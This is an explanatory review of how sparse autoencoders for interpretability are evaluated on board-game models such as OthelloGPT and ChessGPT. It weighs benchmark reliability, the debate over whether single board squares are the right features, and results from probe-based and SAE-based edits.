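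Model size may also matter. Matryoshka SAEs lost their advantage on SCR when Karvonen, Rager and colleagues tested them on Pythia-160M, a language model with about 160 million parameters. ChessGPT is smaller still, so the tie there might have little to do with chess. The team suggests that small language models represent concepts such as professions only weakly. That can't fully explain the ChessGPT tie, because linear probes recover the board state from the model's activations almost perfectly.

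MoE-X is one of the few other methods tested in both settings. After the chess experiments, Yang and colleagues trained versions of it on web text and measured how accurately written descriptions of its neurons predicted their activity. The small version matched an SAE on GPT-2 Small, and the medium version did better. This roughly agrees with the chess result, but it is only one test, and the medium version is also a larger model.

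### Checking the language tests

A mismatch between the two settings may reflect flaws in the language tests rather than in the board scores. The language tests use real text and a real language model, but they check only concepts that have labels, and the model may not represent each of those concepts as a single feature.

One alternative is to work out the features for a task that researchers already understand. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had identified the parts of the model that do this, so they could use labels to build a dictionary of the relevant properties and compare SAEs with it. This bases the ground truth on a known computation in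 a real language model, but *SAEBench* points out that every new task would need its own detailed analysis.

With synthetic data, every true feature is known, but the activations don't come from a trained model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso combined 16,384 features into 768-dimensional activations. They arranged about two thirds of the features in trees, where a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is, and made some features much rarer than others. They trained SAEs with only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

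Several findings from language models reappeared. Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents despite poor reconstruction, while a design called Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor latents. JumpReLU and BatchTopK, the two leading standard designs, performed almost equally well. With a higher L0, latents detected more true cases but also produced more false positives. The best SAEs had an average F1 of about 0.88, against 0.97 for supervised probes, so SAEs can fall well short of probes even when every feature is a direction.

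The ranking of Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic data matched their ranking on Gemma, but their ranking on the chess model did not. This may be partly because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built in the kind of hierarchy that the Matryoshka design is meant to handle. They report that the Matryoshka SAEs' lead was broadly stable when they varied the depth of the hierarchy and other settings. But when they made the strength of each feature vary more, standard SAEs matched the true directions best. Nobody knows which settings resemble a language model, so rankings on synthetic data may not hold for language models either.

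Researchers can also use known features to check the benchmark scores themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* examined six of the SAEBench scores by repeating them with different random seeds, tracking them during training, and, where possible, comparing them with the true quality of SAEs on the synthetic data. SCR and TPP did badly. When the tests removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training continued, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. SCR was also negatively correlated with true quality when it removed many latents.

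The most reliable score was a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. RAVEL and the test based on written descriptions need real language, so the study could not validate them with synthetic data. It left out the absorption test because it diagnoses one particular failure.

This weakens the evidence from language models. Matryoshka SAEs ranked first on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but two of those five tests now look unsuitable for ranking SAEs. Their large advantage on absorption doesn't depend on those two tests, so the disagreement with the ChessGPT ranking probably isn't just noise. The size of their overall advantage is much harder to determine.

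None of these studies directly correlates board-game rankings with language-model rankings. Doing so would mean training SAEs with the same methods on both kinds of model, at comparable sizes and L0s, and checking whether methods that score higher on the board also score higher on language. This looks feasible, since one open-source library already includes most of the methods. But the result would depend heavily on which language score researchers chose. In the reliability study, the average rank correlation between scores on the same language model was 0.44 for four very different SAEs and only 0.08 for variants of a single design.

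## Is the board the right answer key?

Both board scores are based on the assumption that facts such as "a white knight is on f3" are the features an SAE should find. Probes and edits show that OthelloGPT and ChessGPT contain this information, but they don't show that the models store it one square at a time. If the models store it differently, a low score may reflect a flaw in the answer key rather than in the SAE. Researchers argued about this in the comments on Huben's report before Karvonen's team published its scores.

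### The argument over Huben's result

Huben had found good detectors for 9 of 180 square states, and later for 33. Joseph Bloom, who had also trained SAEs on OthelloGPT, replied that this did not show that SAEs had failed. "You don't get to pick the ontology," he wrote. He argued that people find single squares natural and probes can detect their states, but the model may use other concepts. The only latents he clearly expected were ones for "this square is a legal move". He thought researchers would need to know more about the model's algorithm before expecting any others.

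Bloom also argued that the sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations, even if the model stores the parts separately. Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions of length 1, for "white knight on f3" and "white pawn on e4", and both pieces are on those squares. An SAE with one latent for each piece needs two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2. An SAE with one latent for the pair needs a single activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so its penalty is 29% lower, and both SAEs reconstruct the activations perfectly. If the pawn is always on either e4 or e3 when the knight is on f3, two combined latents cover every case, and the SAE doesn't need a latent for the knight alone.

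This led Bloom to predict that groups of latents would classify squares well even where single latents did not. Karvonen and colleagues' results fit the prediction, since their reconstruction scores were far above their coverage scores. But we can't tell from those scores whether the combinations came from the model or from the penalty.

Huben agreed that the penalty was a plausible cause and said someone should test it. He still thought the result mattered, because OthelloGPT might contain one set of concepts that people understand and another that they don't, and an SAE might find many interpretable latents while missing the first set. He worried about the same failure when researchers try to interpret a much more capable AI. This concern holds despite Bloom's objection, because someone looking for a particular concept will miss it if the SAE has split it up, even if the SAE describes the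 model accurately in some other way.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen takes a position between these two. He accepts that a perfect SAE might score well below 1 on coverage, but thinks it reasonable to assume that the models track the board. He cites the evidence from probes and edits, and adds that there are far too many possible games to memorize, so a model may need to track the board to predict legal moves so reliably. These are good reasons to expect the models to contain information about the board, but they don't show that each square has its own feature.

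### Three explanations for a low score

A low score for a property has at least three possible explanations, and probes and edits can only partly separate them:

| Explanation | Linear probe | Edit along the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the property | No better than a simple baseline | No targeted effect |
| The model has a feature for it, but the SAE missed it | Succeeds | Changes predictions as expected |
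| The model stores it in another form | May succeed | May also work |

The last case is difficult because a probe can add directions. If a model has separate features for "knight on f3 with pawn on e4" and "knight on f3 with pawn on e3", a linear probe for the knight can add the two. An edit along the combined direction might work too. Probes and edits can therefore show that the model has and uses the information, but not which units it uses.

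To identify the units, researchers have to check which of the rival descriptions best explains the directions and how later layers use them. They could separately isolate the effect of the sparsity penalty by training an SAE on artificial activations, built from boards in real games, in which every square has its own direction. Any latents for combinations of squares would then come from the SAE.

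### What OthelloGPT computes

*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces how latents in one layer contribute to latents in later layers. He, Ge and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of each attention and MLP block in a smaller OthelloGPT, with six layers and a width of 128. They found latents for the current move, discs on single squares, empty squares and legal moves. These include every type of feature that earlier probing had found, but the paper doesn't report how many squares had a latent.

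In one randomly chosen game, the most active latent in the third attention layer described six squares. The model had gathered two of them from the current move, three from the opponent's move before it, and one from the move before that. The three discs from the opponent's move counted as "mine" when that move was played, so the model had to relabel them as "yours". Another latent detected a flipped disc by combining three consecutive moves along a line, much like a logical "and".

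These examples show the model combining facts about several squares, which partly supports Bloom's view. But He and colleagues studied only a few cases, and the six-square latent came from an SAE, so sparsity may have encouraged the combination. This problem doesn't apply to neurons, which are part of the model itself.

*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024) found many neurons that follow local rules, each of which applies only in certain positions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron in an early layer that marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when B4 and C4 are occupied and someone has just played on A4. Neurons in later layers recognize patterns that make a particular move legal.

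Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. They trained a decision tree to predict each neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

They then tested whether the neurons affect the model's predictions. For each playable square, they chose a pattern that makes a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose rules matched it. For squares outside the central 16, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons clearly affect the predictions, but the model must have other ways to predict these moves.

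This evidence suggests that the right key depends on the layer. In OthelloGPT, neurons in early layers update the state of single squares and later rules depend on it, so single squares are a real intermediate step. Trees that used probe readings of the model's own board state worked about as well as trees that used the true board. By the sixth layer, though, many neurons respond to patterns that make a move legal. The Othello key includes neither these patterns nor legal moves, so an SAE could capture them accurately with little improvement in its score.

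### Starting from the latents

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs and probes at every layer of an OthelloGPT and concluded that SAEs give clearer insight. The SAE maps show which squares appeared most often among the best latents from ten training runs. Corners and edges stood out in the first layer, and central squares became more prominent in layers 2 and 4. The probe maps show how many of the model's neurons point in roughly the same direction as each square's probe. Because the two sets of maps measure different things, comparing them can't show which method describes the model better.

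Du and colleagues also report latents for stable discs, which can't flip again during the game. Stability would be a surprisingly strategic concept for a model trained on random moves, and they acknowledge that the latents may instead detect corner or edge patterns. A corner disc is always stable, so a latent for an occupied corner would also seem to detect stability. Their labels are also questionable because they count any edge disc next to a stable disc as stable, but a white disc beside a black corner can still flip if black plays on its other side.

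The usual test, coverage, measures whether each fact has a matching latent. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, instead looked for a description of each latent in a six-layer transformer that played on a 6×6 board. Zhang used decision trees to predict when each latent was active from about 700 facts, including the contents of squares, flips and recent moves. Trees can combine facts, so a latent for five white discs in a row would count as explained.

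In the first layer, 36% of SAE latents had a tree with an F1 above 0.99, compared with 7% in the last. Zhang concludes that representations become more complex with depth. With a cutoff of 0.90, however, the share rises from 50% in the first layer to 64% in the third and fourth, then falls to 43% in the last. In a second analysis, for 20% of the latents, neither a single tree nor a large collection of trees reached 0.90, which suggests that even 700 facts leave out some of what the latents track. A single tree was enough for 70% of latents in that analysis, but the layer-by-layer figures add up to only 50%, so the exact share is uncertain.

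Zhang argues that any unexplained latents must reflect the model's own representations, because replacing the model's activations with the SAEs' output barely changed its accuracy. This doesn't follow, because Zhang trained the SAEs to preserve the model's predictions rather than to rebuild its activations, and different sets of latents could produce the same predictions.

Zhang perfectly explains several latents that track simple facts, such as "nobody has played on square 16". Outside the centre, this is the same as the square being empty. Karvonen's lists leave out empty squares, so even some of the simplest latents get no credit in the board scores.

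### When a natural key is wrong

A transformer trained on Sudoku is a clear example of a model whose features don't match the obvious answer key. The player fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer that solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Linear probes for the digit in each cell peaked at 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a given digit were perfect in the middle layers.

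The study didn't involve training SAEs, but its results imply that an SAE that perfectly recovered the row, column and box features would score badly against a list of facts such as "the top-left cell contains a 5".

A perfectly accurate probe can also identify the wrong units. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained probes for whether each digit could still go in each Sudoku cell, and these too were perfect in some middle layers. A digit can go in an empty cell if it is missing from the cell's row, column and box, so a probe can get the answer by adding three features. If those features have perpendicular directions of equal length, the probe directions for two cells should have a cosine similarity of 1/3 when the cells share one row, column or box, and 2/3 when they share two. The measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to zero for cells that shared none, so the probes were probably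 reading combinations of row, column and box features. Editing those three features for one cell changed the model's top prediction in 99% of cases.

The high accuracy of OthelloGPT's probes is therefore weak evidence that the model stores squares separately. The single-disc edits by Nanda and colleagues are better evidence, as are the neurons that write to particular squares.

A chess model may represent the board in smaller units than the answer key does. For *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer chess model on 94 million games. They found that the probe direction for a piece was close to the sum of one direction for its colour and another for its type. The model may therefore store "white piece on e5" and "knight on e5" separately. An SAE with a latent for each would then match the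 model, but neither latent would precisely detect a white knight on e5.

A board-based key also relies on a model treating a position the same way however the game reached it. Vafa and colleagues found that this depends on the training data, as Cao and colleagues explain. An OthelloGPT trained on championship games predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The model trained on random games did not behave this way.

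This is a concern for ChessGPT, which learned from human games. Davis and colleagues offer some reassurance. In their own chess model, activations were more alike when different move orders led to the same position than for random pairs of positions, especially in later layers. But different routes to the same position usually share many moves, which could explain some of the similarity. The test is also weaker than the one by Vafa and colleagues because it didn't compare the model's predictions.

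### Editing the board with SAEs

Davis and colleagues also tested whether SAEs help researchers change the model's internal representation of the board. They found the piece the model was about to move and edited the activations to remove it, without changing the text of the game. They then summed the probability the model gave to moves that would be legal without that piece.

The average probability was 88.8% for edits based on linear probes and about 41% for edits based on SAEs. These figures were reported as success rates, but they are not the share of edits that worked. The unedited model also scored 41.0%, because it already gave some probability to moves with other pieces, so the SAE edits did almost nothing. The probe-based edits closed about 81% of the gap between 41.0% and the 99.7% that the unedited model gives to legal moves on the real board.

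The SAE edits used two methods. In one, the researchers trained a linear probe on the latents and used the SAE's decoder to turn its weights into a direction in activation space. In the other, they subtracted the average latent activations without a given piece from the averages with it. If $\bar{f}_1$ and $\bar{f}_0$ are the averages with and without the piece, the decoder turns the difference into

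$$W_d(\bar{f}_1 - \bar{f}_0) = \bar{\hat{x}}_1 - \bar{\hat{x}}_0$$

The right-hand side is the difference between the average reconstructions. If the SAE reconstructs well, this is almost the same as the difference between the average raw activations. It also picks up anything that tends to accompany the piece, such as the stage of the game. The failure may therefore come from subtracting averages rather than from the SAE. The researchers didn't try the same subtraction on raw activations, which would have separated these explanations.

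The team also tested only one SAE per layer, a Gated SAE with 12,288 latents. They had compared several sizes, but one SAE per layer can't show whether other designs or sparsity levels would work better. These SAEs seem to have lost much of the information about the board. Probes trained on their latents at best matched a linear probe on the third layer's activations, and were usually worse than a probe on the model's input embeddings. So while the result is good evidence against these particular edits, it is only weak evidence against SAEs in general.

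Zhang had more success with SAE edits, though only in a single game. Zhang switched off ten latents related to an opponent's disc on one square, and the probability of moves that would be legal only without that disc rose from 20% to 34%. Switching off an unrelated latent left it at 20%. Because the edit involved ten latents, it also suggests that information about a single square can be spread across many.

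The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In Davis and colleagues' model, linear probes recovered the board most accurately at layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. They suggest that edits at later layers come after the model has used the board. An SAE test at the layer where probes are most accurate may therefore miss the layers where the board matters most.

### What the "check" latents miss

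A perfect score can also be misleading. In one of the ChessGPT SAEs, 30 latents perfectly detected whether the player to move was in check. Jon Kutasov and David Steinberg studied them in a five-day project, *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, and found that some represented specific kinds of check, such as check from a knight or check from a rook or queen at the side. Coverage doesn't measure this extra detail.

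Forcing the latents to be active made king moves more likely, but it also raised the probability of characters that can't occur at that point in the notation. Almost half of the SAE's latents were active mainly at one kind of place in the text, such as after a full stop or a capture symbol. Kutasov and Steinberg therefore think that many of the 30 latents don't affect predictions at the point where Karvonen's team tested them.

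The latents also miss some of the model's information about check. Almost all of them are inactive without the "+", yet the model still predicts legal moves more often than the researchers would expect if the check had no effect on its predictions. When the "+" was the next character, the model predicted it about 97% of the time, so it can usually detect a check before the symbol appears. It probably has another representation of check that these 30 latents don't capture. Scoring all 4,096 latents on games without the "+" would help show whether the SAE missed that representation or captured it in other latents.
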